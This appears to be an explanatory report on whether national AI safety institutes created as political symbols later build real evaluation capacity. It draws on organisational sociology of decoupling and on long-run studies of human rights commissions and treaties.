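# Do AI safety institutes founded as symbols later gain real technical capacity?

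## What are AI safety institutes, and when is one only symbolic?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems or develops methods for testing them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed, either creating a new organisation or giving the role to an existing office. The British institute had dozens of researchers within a year. Others opened with little more than a name, a director and staff borrowed from other parts of government, and it was unclear whether they would ever run their own tests.

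These institutes often change names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. By November 2026 the American one had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported. "AI safety institute" is still a convenient label for all of them.

### From Bletchley to a network

Most accounts credit Britain with the idea of an AI safety institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its press release from the summit, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described the institute as a permanent version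 of the taskforce. The institute's mission, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The United States announced its own institute, also in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

On 21 May 2024, at the second summit, held in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on a short text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They commended work to create and expand institutes, set out in cautious terms what cooperation "may include", and stated their ambition to form a network.

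Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join that network, while Kenya joined without having signed. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the American secretaries of commerce and state confirmed Kenya in September as the last founding member. The ten members (nine countries and the European Union) first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the members' institutes and offices as "technical organisations" and promised work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries.

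That description did not fully fit some members, because a country could join the network before it had an institute. CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a hint that they would set up institutes later. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD.AI website, also lists France and Australia among the countries that had yet to announce a dedicated body.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, describes a meeting of the same ten members in Seoul that year, by which time they had finished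 their first guidance document on good evaluation practice.

An institute's main job is to evaluate AI models. Its staff give a model a series of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Araujo and colleagues group the rest of the work under research, standards and cooperation. They also stress that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, so they needed a company's consent to access its unreleased models.

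The EU AI Office differs from the others because it enforces the EU's AI Act and can sanction companies. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, argues that the Office is not an AI safety institute. It is still worth following alongside the others because it holds the EU's seat in the network and evaluating models is one of its tasks.

The table gives the starting conditions. Most entries come from CFG and from Araujo and colleagues, with some dates from CSIS. The Indian entry relies on veda.ng, a personal blog, and the German one on *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). A dash marks a detail missing from all of these sources. Australia and Kenya joined the network before announcing an institute and had no starting budget to list.

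| Body | Founded, announced or designated | Host | First announced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear |
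| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission (DG Connect) | €46.5 million, from existing budgets |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | — | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50 million, granted in 2022 |
| France's AI Evaluation Center | May 2024 | Two public research bodies, Inria and LNE | Unclear |
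| South Korea's institute | May 2024 | — | — |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | ₹204.6 million for a wider "safe and trusted AI" programme |
| German AI Safety and Security Institute | June 2026 | Federal cybersecurity office and Federal Network Agency | — |

### A symbol, or an institute still hiring?

Sociologists who study organisations use the term *symbolic adoption* for founding a body mainly for the standing it brings, without giving it the means to do its stated work. *Decoupling* is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structure or policy and what its people do, as when a company publishes an environmental policy but runs its factories as before. *Recoupling* happens when practice later comes to match the policy, and sociologists have several rival explanations for it.

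*Means–ends decoupling* is a related but different failure, in which an organisation does all of its stated work but the work does little to achieve its intended goal. For example, an institute might carefully test every major model and publish the results, yet no developer or minister ever changes a decision because of them. Such an institute would have real technical capacity, whether or not it made anyone safer.

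Governments received credit for their AI safety institutes early, which gives some reason to suspect symbolism. They tended to announce the institutes at or around summits, and the Seoul signatories commended each other for creating them when few had tested anything. CFG attributes part of the spread to competition among countries that each wanted to shape international AI governance. It also observed in 2024 that some institutes' stated goals might differ from their visible actions. None of this proves that a particular government was insincere. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and a minister may want both publicity and a working institute. It is easier to check whether the institute received the means to do its work.

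Even that check fails in the first year, because symbolic institutes and young ones are both small, with borrowed staff and no published tests. CFG compared early progress by counting days from the announcement of each body's leadership. After 81 days, the British institute had published a progress report and hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. The American institute took 74 days to hire the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. After 104 days, the EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist. CFG read the delay as a sign that the Office might be the wrong place for an institute's work. That may be so, but a difference of a few weeks at that age is weak evidence, and slow recruitment procedures could produce it even in a body that fully intends to hire.

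Germany's institute is still too new to classify. The country's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish it, two years after Germany signed the Seoul statement. According to Pralle and colleagues, the institute began as a "virtual" body, with a nucleus drawn from existing capacity at the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. A government spokesperson said in early August that this nucleus was already at work. The government has promised a second phase with a broader remit and more capacity, but in the summer of 2026 it had yet to settle the institute's permanent legal form, its location or how freely it could spend. The facts so far fit both a symbolic institute and a sensible start made before the money and the statute are in place.

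A young institute differs from a symbolic one in how it changes over time. The young institute fills its vacancies, makes its seconded staff permanent or replaces them with permanent staff, and needs less outside help with its second test than with its first. A symbolic institute keeps renewing the secondments. Telling them apart requires comparing at least two dates, because an institute with 20 staff today may have grown from five or shrunk from 40.

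### What would show real capacity

Technical capacity is the ability to design, run, repeat and publish evaluations of advanced models. Outsiders can seldom watch this work, but it needs inputs that leave traces. France's evaluation institute wrote a 2026 paper for the network about working with scarce resources. According to AISI's summary, the paper names most of these inputs: time, computing power, access and expertise. Steady funding is also needed, since it pays for the rest.

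The number of evaluators on the payroll is probably the best sign of an institute's technical capacity. An evaluator is a technical employee who designs or runs tests. A published staff total may combine evaluators with people who write policy, organise meetings or manage contracts. It may also count secondees, employees whom another ministry or institute lends for a year or two, as full-time staff even if they spend most of the week on their old job.

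An invented example shows how far the total can shrink. Suppose an institute lists 30 staff. Twelve work there full time, and the other 18 are shared with other agencies and give the institute 40% of their time. In full-time posts that makes

12 + (18 × 0.4) = 12 + 7.2 = 19.2.

If evaluators account for a third of that working time, the institute has the equivalent of 6.4 full-time evaluators, about a fifth of the number of people on its staff page. The figure also depends on which staff are evaluators. If ten of the 30 people are evaluators, the institute has the equivalent of ten full-time evaluators when all ten are full-time staff but only four when all ten are shared staff, and the staff page could be the same in both cases.

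Secondees can still be useful. *AI Safety Institutes* recommends expert secondments as one way for countries with less money to build skill, since every institute competes with richly funded AI companies for engineers. The test is whether the institute keeps that skill after the secondee leaves.

Computing power matters more for some tests than for others. Evaluators need little hardware to test a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own servers, because they can send tasks through the company's interface. They need many expensive chips to run a large open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and testing AI agents over long tasks multiplies the number of runs. It therefore matters whether the institute controls its computing power, so that its staff can start a large run at short notice without asking another agency for time on its machine.

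National totals are a poor guide to how much computing power an institute can use. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. An institute in one of those countries may have a guaranteed share of such a machine or no share at all. An institute can also borrow computing power from abroad, which can support real work for as long as the lender agrees. The partnership that Britain and Canada announced in 2024, for example, covered shared computing resources.

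Developer access is an arrangement by which an AI company lets an institute test its models. It is most useful when it allows *pre-deployment testing*, which takes place before the developer releases the model, or testing with the safeguards removed. *AI Safety Institutes* draws two distinctions that are lost when an announcement says only that an institute has "access". The first is between black-box access, where testers send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access, where they can examine the model's internals. The second is between access to the model before its final tuning and access after it. An institute with only black-box access to the finished product can learn what an ordinary customer would see, but may miss what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

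An institute's agreements with developers can go unused. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute, said that it had commitments from all the leading developers to work with it on tests, CSIS reported. Such commitments are useful, but the evidence of capacity is a completed test with a named model, a date and a description of the access. The EU AI Office has legal guarantees of access that most institutes lack, but it also needs people who can use them. Capacity may also lead to access, as well as result from it. Some AI companies told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, rather than because it had been first, though CFG describes this evidence as anecdotal.

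Tests that an institute ran itself come closest to direct evidence of technical ability, but an institute can get credit for work that others did. A government can commission a testing tool from a contractor and issue it under the institute's name. An institute can also be listed as a participant in a joint testing exercise when it supplied translations and a partner ran the models. The network's 2026 guidance describes some of the work of running a test: choosing benchmarks to fit a stated objective, adjusting the set-up until the model performs as well as it can, keeping logs and tracking down bugs. People who have done this work can explain their settings and repeat the test when a new model appears. Repeated tests are better evidence than a single report, which could be the work of a consultant who has since left.

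A short list of publications is harder to interpret, because an institute might be doing more than it can show. Canada's institute argued in 2026 that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as data on chemical or biological hazards. Some national security tests may never become public. But secrecy becomes a less plausible explanation with each year that no developer or partner institute mentions working with the institute on a test.

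An institute can offer evaluators a career only if its funding extends beyond one budget year, and the announced figures are misleading. They cover different periods. Canada's C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, while the American $10 million was for a single year, with Congress deciding the next sum. The money also may not be new. The EU AI Office's first budget, for example, came out of existing funds. Singapore's S$50 million grant dates from 2022, two years before the centre became the country's safety institute, and CFG could not establish how much of it remained. The Indian figure is a budget line for a whole programme, so it is at best an upper limit on what the institute could receive.

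Even the best-known figure, Britain's, is ambiguous. Araujo and colleagues list it as £100 million until 2030, which would be less than £17 million a year over six years. CFG describes an initial investment of more than £100 million and a commitment to keep annual funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030, which could come to far more. None of these announcements shows what an institute spent. The blogger at veda.ng suggests asking how much cash a government released in a given year instead of how much it pledged at a summit. That is a better question, but few governments make it easy to answer.

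### Why counting institutes says little

Simply counting institutes leaves all of this out. The clearest example is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Its researchers checked 130 yes-or-no items for each country, grouped them under 22 indicators, and graded each country on every indicator as S (the highest), A, B, C or D.

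One of the 130 items is whether the country has established a national AI safety institute or an equivalent body. The researchers list the government's own documents establishing the institute as the source for the answer. The item belongs to the indicator on coordination and regulation, where having an institute is enough to raise a country from D to C. It does not affect whether the country reaches B or A, and counts again only as one of seven requirements for an S.

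A second indicator, on capacity for safety research and risk assessment, is even easier to meet. A country earns a B just by having a national AI safety research institution, laboratory or programme. An institute with a director and a website but no evaluators could plausibly qualify under both indicators. None of the 130 items covers how many evaluators an institute employs or how much computing power it controls.

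The World Internet Conference's assessment covers far more than institutes, and it distinguishes adopting a rule from carrying it out. Stanford HAI similarly cautions that its count of national AI strategies records what governments have published and should be read as intent. The conference's results suggest how wide the gap between adoption and implementation can be. More than half of the 24 countries (at least 13) had stable arrangements for coordination and regulation, but fewer than 40% (at most nine) had them for adversarial testing and system-level evaluation. The assessment attributes the uneven progress in testing and safety research to their dependence on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment.

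Even the lower figure probably makes governments look more capable than they are. The testing indicator counts published results from any domestic institution, and its sources include companies' own reports on their models. A country with a strong AI company could score well on it even if its safety institute had never tested a model.

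## Why might a structure adopted for show later become real?

Sociologists were studying the gap between an organisation's title and its work long before AI safety institutes existed. Much of their research goes back to Meyer and Rowan's essay *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which draws its examples from American schools, hospitals and companies. Meyer and Rowan asked why modern organisations keep adding departments, posts and programmes that often seem to coordinate nobody's work. Later researchers asked how such a structure can come to do its job. Their case studies point to three routes: the staff carry out the mandate, someone in authority enforces it, or the organisation's public promises make it hard to ignore.

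### Why organisations adopt structures they do not use

The standard explanation for formal rules and offices in the 1970s was efficiency. As work becomes more complex, people need them to coordinate it, so organisations that have them do better. Meyer and Rowan accepted part of this but pointed out that this explanation assumes people follow the organisation chart. Field researchers kept finding that employees broke the rules, many decisions had no effect, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much.

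Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt such structures to gain legitimacy. People share beliefs about what a proper organisation contains. The essay calls these beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether the structure works in the case at hand, not that they are false. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, says that such a myth begins as a solution to a problem that many people recognise, and becomes fixed once they widely believe it is the proper solution.

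An organisation with the expected parts finds it easier to attract support, whether or not those parts do anything useful. A company's economists may produce forecasts that nobody reads or believes, but the forecasts reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can cite them as proof that they were careful. A company without the expected parts looks negligent, which can raise its insurance premiums and legal liability. The parts are also easy to add, because there are plenty of ready-made models to copy.

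Problems arise when people try to work by the approved structure. General rules fit particular cases badly, and different audiences want incompatible things. Prestige can also be expensive. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains reputation, and perhaps grants, but gets less teaching for its money. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses and found problems with each. An organisation can refuse the expected structure and lose support, or cut itself off from outsiders it needs. It can admit that the structure does not suit the work, which defeats the purpose of having it. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is inadequate.

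Decoupling avoids these problems by keeping the structure in place while employees work as circumstances require. Managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect their work closely. Managers also define goals as activities, so a hospital aims to treat patients rather than cure them, and they play down figures on results. Employees sort out the remaining conflicts informally.

The gap persists because everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith. Inspections could undermine that assumption, so managers keep them rare or turn them into a ritual. Accrediting agencies, boards and ministries also tend not to look closely, because it is easier to accept an organisation's credentials than to check its work. Meyer and Rowan noticed that the American federal government usually evaluated social programmes that it only partly controlled, but not those it controlled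 entirely. If they are right, a government that founded a body for show would be less likely than most to commission a thorough review of it.

The essay is theoretical. It illustrates its claims with examples but does not test them, and it closes with hypotheses for others to study. It also leaves some room for change. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a scale according to how easily outsiders can judge their output. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate. An organisation can move along this scale when people clarify the techniques of its trade or the standards for judging it. Meyer and Rowan also wrote that employees who display commitment in public commit themselves "to making things work out backstage". In the essay, this effort keeps the façade presentable, but some later researchers found that it could also close the gap between the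 façade and the organisation's actual work.

### Staff who carry out the mandate

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes one such case in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal budgeting procedure under outside pressure, but its established officials kept allocating money by their own judgement. Because someone has to operate even a ceremonial procedure, the agency recruited employees with the right training, and they tended to believe in the method. As these employees grew in number and influence, they began to use the procedure to allocate money. Tilcsik called them "the reformists", according to *Microfoundations of decoupling* (Vo, Culié and Mounoud, 2016).

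Tilcsik followed one agency where the change succeeded, so he could trace the order of events but could not show how often structures adopted for show become real, or how many specialists in similar posts gave up or left. The country was also changing. Officials from the communist period were going to retire eventually, and their younger replacements might have brought new habits anyway.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act pushed a dam-building agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, to hire similar newcomers. The act, in force from 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project, and its alternatives, before deciding on it. Espeland (1998), in *The Struggle for Water*, traced how this affected the Bureau's plan for Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. The Bureau's older engineers were committed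 to the dam, but the specialists it hired for the environmental studies were not. These specialists treated the comparison of alternatives as a real task and developed a formal procedure for it. In 1981 the government chose a plan without the dam.

In Espeland's account, new staff prevailed over old, but the conflict also changed the values of the engineers and the Yavapai. The specialists' contribution cannot be isolated, because opponents could also sue over a poor study and the Yavapai campaigned against the dam for years. The change was also partial, since courts have largely excused the Bureau from these reviews when it is just operating dams it has already built.

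The specialists in both cases had learned their standards elsewhere, and their employers needed their skills even to keep up appearances. This is less true of employees who take on a symbolic duty on top of another job. Vo and colleagues cite Michael Lounsbury's 2001 research on recycling programmes at American colleges and universities. Employees who were given recycling as extra work showed little interest in it, and their programmes were little more than blue bins scattered around campus. An organisation that staffs a new office with people who keep their old duties might get a similar result.

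Skilled and committed reformers may still fail. In *The Case for an Inhabited Institutionalism in Organizational Research*, Hallett and Hawbaker (2020) look at how people interact at work and how closely those interactions are tied to the organisation and to wider expectations. They object to explaining change by the efforts of individual actors. On this view, whether a reform takes hold depends on the reformers' colleagues and superiors as well as the reformers themselves.

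### Someone starts to check

Meyer and Rowan took many of their examples of decoupling from schools, and a leading study of enforcement is also set in one. For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school. Accountability, meaning that schools and teachers should answer for their results, had been official policy for some time, but teachers still ran their classrooms largely as they liked. Then a new principal took the policy literally, monitoring classrooms and pressing teachers to follow standard practices. According to Carrigan's *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), Hallett showed how teachers and administrators tied their everyday work back to the policy, and how much of this happened through their dealings with one another.

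The teachers called the result "turmoil". They had built their working lives around the autonomy they lost, and they fought the principal over it. Meyer and Rowan would probably have expected this, since they thought inspection lowers morale because it implies that not everyone is already competent.

Two years of observation in one school can show how enforcement works from day to day, but not whether other schools would react the same way or whether the pupils learned more. Enforcement can also rely less on a determined principal. Vo and colleagues cite research by Spillane, Parise and Sherer (2011) on four public elementary schools, whose leaders used organisational routines to connect policy with practice.

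Hallett's principal worked inside the organisation and had authority over its employees. In *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation* (2018), De Bree and Stoopendaal asked how outside regulators affect the gap between policy and practice in the organisations they regulate. The effect plausibly depends largely on what inspectors check. If they check only that a written procedure exists, they reward paperwork and may even widen the gap. Paperwork is no longer enough when inspectors watch employees use the procedure.

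The lesson only partly applies to a government office that no regulator supervises. The closest it has to inspectors are auditors, legislative committees and the ministry that funds it, all of which may lack the expertise to judge technical work.

Enforcement also requires an enforcer who wants the work done. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) argues that policymakers' pressure to adopt a practice can itself be symbolic, whereas sociologists usually assume that policymakers expect organisations to take the practice seriously. A minister might call for rigorous testing to satisfy an audience, and be content with a press release. If so, strong official language is weak evidence of enforcement. A consequence for failing to deliver, such as a lost budget or a replaced director, would be better evidence.

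### Promises that others can check

Public promises can put pressure on an organisation even when no outsider has authority over it. The Equator Principles are voluntary rules by which banks assess the environmental and social risks of large projects, such as dams and pipelines, before financing them. Ten banks adopted the rules in 2003 and many others followed, but critics suspected that some had signed mainly for their reputations. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert studied the stories people in and around these banks told about the rules.

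In rough outline, a bank signs without planning to change much. But once it claims to be a responsible lender, campaigners can hold it to that claim. They ask about particular loans, and the bank must answer or look hypocritical. To answer well, it needs employees who know the projects and a procedure for reviewing them. Having both makes further steps easier and retreat more embarrassing. The "creeping commitment" and "moral entrapment" of the title refer to the way backing out gradually becomes harder.

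The main weakness of this evidence is that it consists largely of what people said. A banker who describes a growing commitment may be reporting a real change, or may just be keeping up appearances more skilfully. Such accounts don't show whether a bank refused or altered a harmful loan. The process also needs critics with enough patience and information to compare the bank's promises with what it does, which is harder when the promises are vague. Critics can more easily show that an organisation failed to test a named product by a certain date than that it failed to "promote cooperation".

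### Why the gap can last

Researchers found these routes by studying organisations where something had changed, which may make recoupling look more likely than it is. Westphal and Zajac's *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) covers a larger group, made up of large American companies that had announced share buybacks. When a company buys back its own shares, it returns money to shareholders and tends to please the market. An announcement does not oblige the company to buy anything, and some companies never carried out their plans.

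Westphal and Zajac compared companies statistically over several years. Empty announcements were more common where the chief executive had more power over the board, where the company had previously announced a policy without carrying it out, and where it shared directors with companies that had done so. Leaders who learned that an announcement was enough were more likely to rely on one again, so experience had the opposite effect from the one in Tilcsik's agency.

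This study has the strength of comparing companies that kept their word with companies that did not, and share purchases are easy to measure. It is harder to establish why a company did not buy, because it may have dropped a sincere plan when its share price rose or when it needed the cash. A buyback also requires no new skill, so the study has little bearing on organisations that want to act but do not know how, a problem that development researchers call a capability trap.

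Vo and colleagues studied a façade from inside the company that built it, a multinational with 40,000 employees and 200 plants. In 2001 the company made an acquisition that helped to double its size, and it wanted to reassure financial analysts that it could manage the transition. A prestigious consulting firm recommended knowledge management, then a fashionable set of methods for getting employees to record and share what they know. Top managers presented it to employees as a strategic tool, but they wanted it to be cheap and to change little. They appointed a chief knowledge officer and 14 knowledge managers (about one for every 2,900 employees), some of them part-time, to run two internal websites.

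From 2004 to 2008 one of the researchers spent a day at the company every two weeks. She and her colleagues gathered documents, notes from 20 meetings and 15 interviews with top managers and other employees. They then interviewed seven of the knowledge managers, in two two-hour sessions each. Use of the websites stayed very low. In 2006 top management abolished the post of chief knowledge officer, and the company stopped mentioning knowledge management in its internal communications. Even so, the knowledge manager posts and the websites remained.

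All seven suffered from stress, but they dealt with their situation differently. Vo and colleagues sorted the employees' experiences into four types: "trapped missionaries", "recognized opportunists", "disoriented escapees" and "safe servants". They criticize earlier research for treating people in symbolic posts as either decoration or successful reformers. They argue that how these employees interpreted and coped with the gap also helps explain why it lasted.

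The typology is based on only seven people in one company, but the researchers had chosen the knowledge managers who were most committed to the work. If committed staff could close a gap unaided, this group should have had a good chance. They lacked day-to-day support from their managers, and few other employees wanted what they offered. Tilcsik's reformists, by contrast, gained enough influence to change how the agency allocated money. It is reasonable to guess that influence made the difference, though two cases cannot prove it.

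### Real work with little effect

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, doubt that the gap between policy and practice is still the main concern. Growing demand for accountability and transparency puts organisations under pressure to do what their policies prescribe, and this pressure is spreading to more areas, from protecting the environment to raising employees' morale. In many of these areas, it is unclear whether the prescribed activity serves the goal. Bromley and Powell therefore expect this gap between activity and goal, which they call means–ends decoupling, to become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice.

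Meyer and Rowan's hospital avoids information on cure rates. A hospital that fits Bromley and Powell's account might collect a great deal of information, but mostly about whether staff followed the approved steps. Bromley and Powell expect such an organisation to become more complex as it adds people and units to monitor its own activities. They also expect it to remain in a state of permanent reform, presumably because it never gets results that confirm its current arrangement works. They add that the monitoring often takes resources away from the organisation's goal.

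Bromley and Powell make this argument in a critical review of existing research. They did not count the two kinds of gap across a sample of organisations, so their view of which is more common is a reasoned expectation. It is also hard to test, because a researcher would have to know what an activity achieved, and that is unclear in the cases where the problem arises.

Their argument still changes how one should interpret the apparent successes. The principal in Hallett's study brought teaching into line with policy, but this does not show that the policy was good for the pupils. Similarly, a bank could review every project under the Equator Principles and keep financing much the same projects as before.

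### What to expect in a government testing body

A body that tests AI models probably belongs near the middle of Meyer and Rowan's scale. Another laboratory can in principle repeat a test on the same model and compare the scores, which makes empty claims risky. But few outsiders have the necessary access, and the methods are unsettled enough that even specialists can disagree about what a good test is. As testing standards become clearer, pretending to have technical capacity should become harder.

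The table turns each account into expectations that staff lists, budgets and published tests could contradict.

| Account | What should come first | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting ceremony (Meyer and Rowan) | The founding brings a government praise and standing | The body survives with vague goals, few outside reviews and little growth in evaluators | It builds up its own testing with no pressure from staff, superiors or critics |
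| Staff (Tilcsik; Espeland) | Specialists take full-time posts | They gain influence over budgets and plans, and begin to run their own tests | Able specialists stay for years and still run no tests |
| Enforcement (Hallett; De Bree and Stoopendaal) | Someone with power over money or jobs starts to check the work | Testing increases soon afterwards, perhaps with disputes and resignations | Testing increases where nobody checks, or checks change nothing |
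| Public promises (Haack and colleagues) | The body makes a specific promise in public | Partners or critics cite it, and the government supplies the means to keep it | The promise lapses and nobody pays a price |
| Learned decoupling (Westphal and Zajac) | Leaders face weak oversight and have got away with empty announcements before | They make new announcements without providing the means | The same leaders begin to fund and carry out what they announce |
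| Coping inside a façade (Vo and colleagues) | Specialists work without support from above or demand for their results | Posts and websites remain, but few people use the work | Unsupported specialists build up testing anyway |
| Means–ends decoupling (Bromley and Powell) | The body does its stated work under growing scrutiny | Tests, procedures and reorganisations multiply, while developers and ministers decide as before | Developers or ministers change decisions because of the tests |

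Growth in technical capacity alone is not evidence for any of the three routes, because a government that always meant its institute to work would also hire evaluators and publish tests, without pressure from reformers, inspectors or critics. When and where capacity grows is more informative. If staff are the cause, specialists should arrive before any demand for results, which may never come. If enforcement is the cause, a previously idle office should become active soon after a legislature or ministry makes its funding depend on results. If promises are the cause, capacity should grow mainly in the areas the government made promises about.

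How a government came to copy the idea of an institute may also matter. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* separates two accounts of imitation that sociologists have grouped together. In one, people adopt a structure for show and keep it apart from their real work. In the other, people cannot imagine doing things any other way, so they should copy much more of the model in their daily practice. A government that mainly wanted a seat at summits could therefore copy only the British institute's name, while one that regarded that institute as simply the normal way to test AI would also copy its hiring and test procedures.

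The routes can also combine, as they did in Arizona, where a law led the Bureau to hire specialists and also gave opponents a way to challenge it in court. When an institute gains several kinds of support at once, it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Estimating the odds would require statistical comparisons across many countries, which the case studies don't provide. The most useful institutes to compare would be those with only one kind of support. One with able full-time evaluators but no pressure from above would resemble both the agency Tilcsik studied, in its early years, and the company Vo and colleagues studied, which had very different outcomes.

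## What have long-run studies of other public bodies found?

Researchers have statistically compared many countries on human rights and environmental protection, two fields in which governments have spent decades signing treaties and founding offices. Most of these studies measure results, such as how many people a state tortures or how much carbon dioxide a country emits, which is a harder standard to meet than whether an office has staff and does its job. Some found delayed improvement, while others found almost none.

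### Human rights commissions

A national human rights institution is a body that a government creates to protect and promote human rights in its own country. Some are commissions that mainly give advice, and others are ombudsmen who investigate individual complaints. They are probably the closest parallel to AI safety institutes, because governments often founded them to look respectable abroad and gave some of them very limited mandates.

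In 2013 the sociologists Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez published a study of national human rights institutions, using data from more than 120 countries from 1981 to 2004. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Education, where Ramirez was a professor, countries that founded an institution went on to have less torture, unjust killing and arbitrary imprisonment, whether or not the government had been sincere. Cole and Ramirez found this for every type of institution, but they found no such improvement in civil and political rights, such as voting and free speech.

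Abuses did not fall until about five years after a commission was founded, and before that they seemed to rise. Ramirez attributed the early rise to increased reporting, and compared it to an employer adopting a sexual harassment policy. Complaints go up at first because people feel more able to make them, and behaviour changes later. If this is right, anyone who judged a commission by the abuse figures in its third year would have thought it useless or even harmful.

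Indonesia is the study's most striking example. President Suharto's government set up a commission in 1993, shortly before an international conference on human rights, and appointed generals to it. Critics said Suharto only wanted to make the country look good. But the members began to take their role "at least somewhat seriously", as Ramirez put it, and identified prisoners the state had jailed without a clear charge or trial. By 1998, five years after the founding, there were fewer abuses overall. However, Suharto fell from power that same year, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the commission.

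Argentina's record was less steady. A new government created a commission to investigate past abuses, but during the economic downturn of the 1990s the police and other authorities returned to excessive force, torture and arbitrary detention. New reforms came after 2003, and reports of abuse rose again before they declined. Most of that decline must have come after 2004, when the study's data end. Age therefore seems to help on average, but the gains can be lost in a bad decade.

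The end date also limits what the study can show about age. A commission founded in 2000 contributes only four years of data, so the evidence for late improvement comes entirely from commissions founded in the 1990s or earlier. Some governments set up commissions because they are already reforming, so it is also difficult to separate the effect of the commission from the effect of the reform.

Ramirez thought physical abuses fell while violations of civil and political rights did not because nearly every government agrees that torture and extrajudicial killing are serious wrongs. Human rights organisations had concentrated their pressure on those abuses. Governments disagree much more about free speech and voting. On this account, a body founded for show is more likely to become useful if outsiders agree on what it should achieve and press for it.

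### Human rights treaties

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined a government's formal promise separately from outside pressure to keep it. They followed 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and graded each one yearly from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression), based mainly on the US State Department's annual human rights reports. They also counted how many of the six core United Nations human rights treaties each state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to.

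In simplified form, their main model was

grade this year = a + b₁ × (grade last year) + b₂ × (treaties ratified) + b₃ × (memberships) + controls + error.

The model controls for national income, trade, democracy and population. It also includes last year's grade, so b₂ and b₃ show whether treaties and memberships help predict a state's behaviour beyond what its recent record predicts. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui estimated the model with ordered probit, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between grades.

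Grades were worse in states that had ratified more treaties and better in states with more memberships. In the model, an average autocracy with a typical number of memberships has a 28% chance of widespread repression if it has ratified none of the six treaties and a 42% chance if it has ratified all of them. Among autocracies that have ratified all six, the chance drops from 46% with no memberships to 37% with many. Democracies had better records overall but followed the same pattern.

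Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises". The treaties' committees collected information but could not punish anyone, so a repressive government could ratify at little risk and enjoy the credit. *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, a related study by Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, reports that governments with very bad human rights records ratify at similar rates to those with good ones. But as more states signed, the principles in the treaties became harder to reject openly. Activists could then use them to embarrass governments, including some that had never ratified.

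The evidence that treaties don't help on their own is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, in a version of the model that left out last year's grade, the treaty coefficient shrank from −0.069 to −0.034 and lost statistical significance. The benefit of memberships in international organisations held up, but some of it may reflect reverse causation, since people can join these organisations more easily where the state does not repress them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui got much the same result when they lagged all the explanatory factors, but a short lag may not solve the problem if memberships change slowly.

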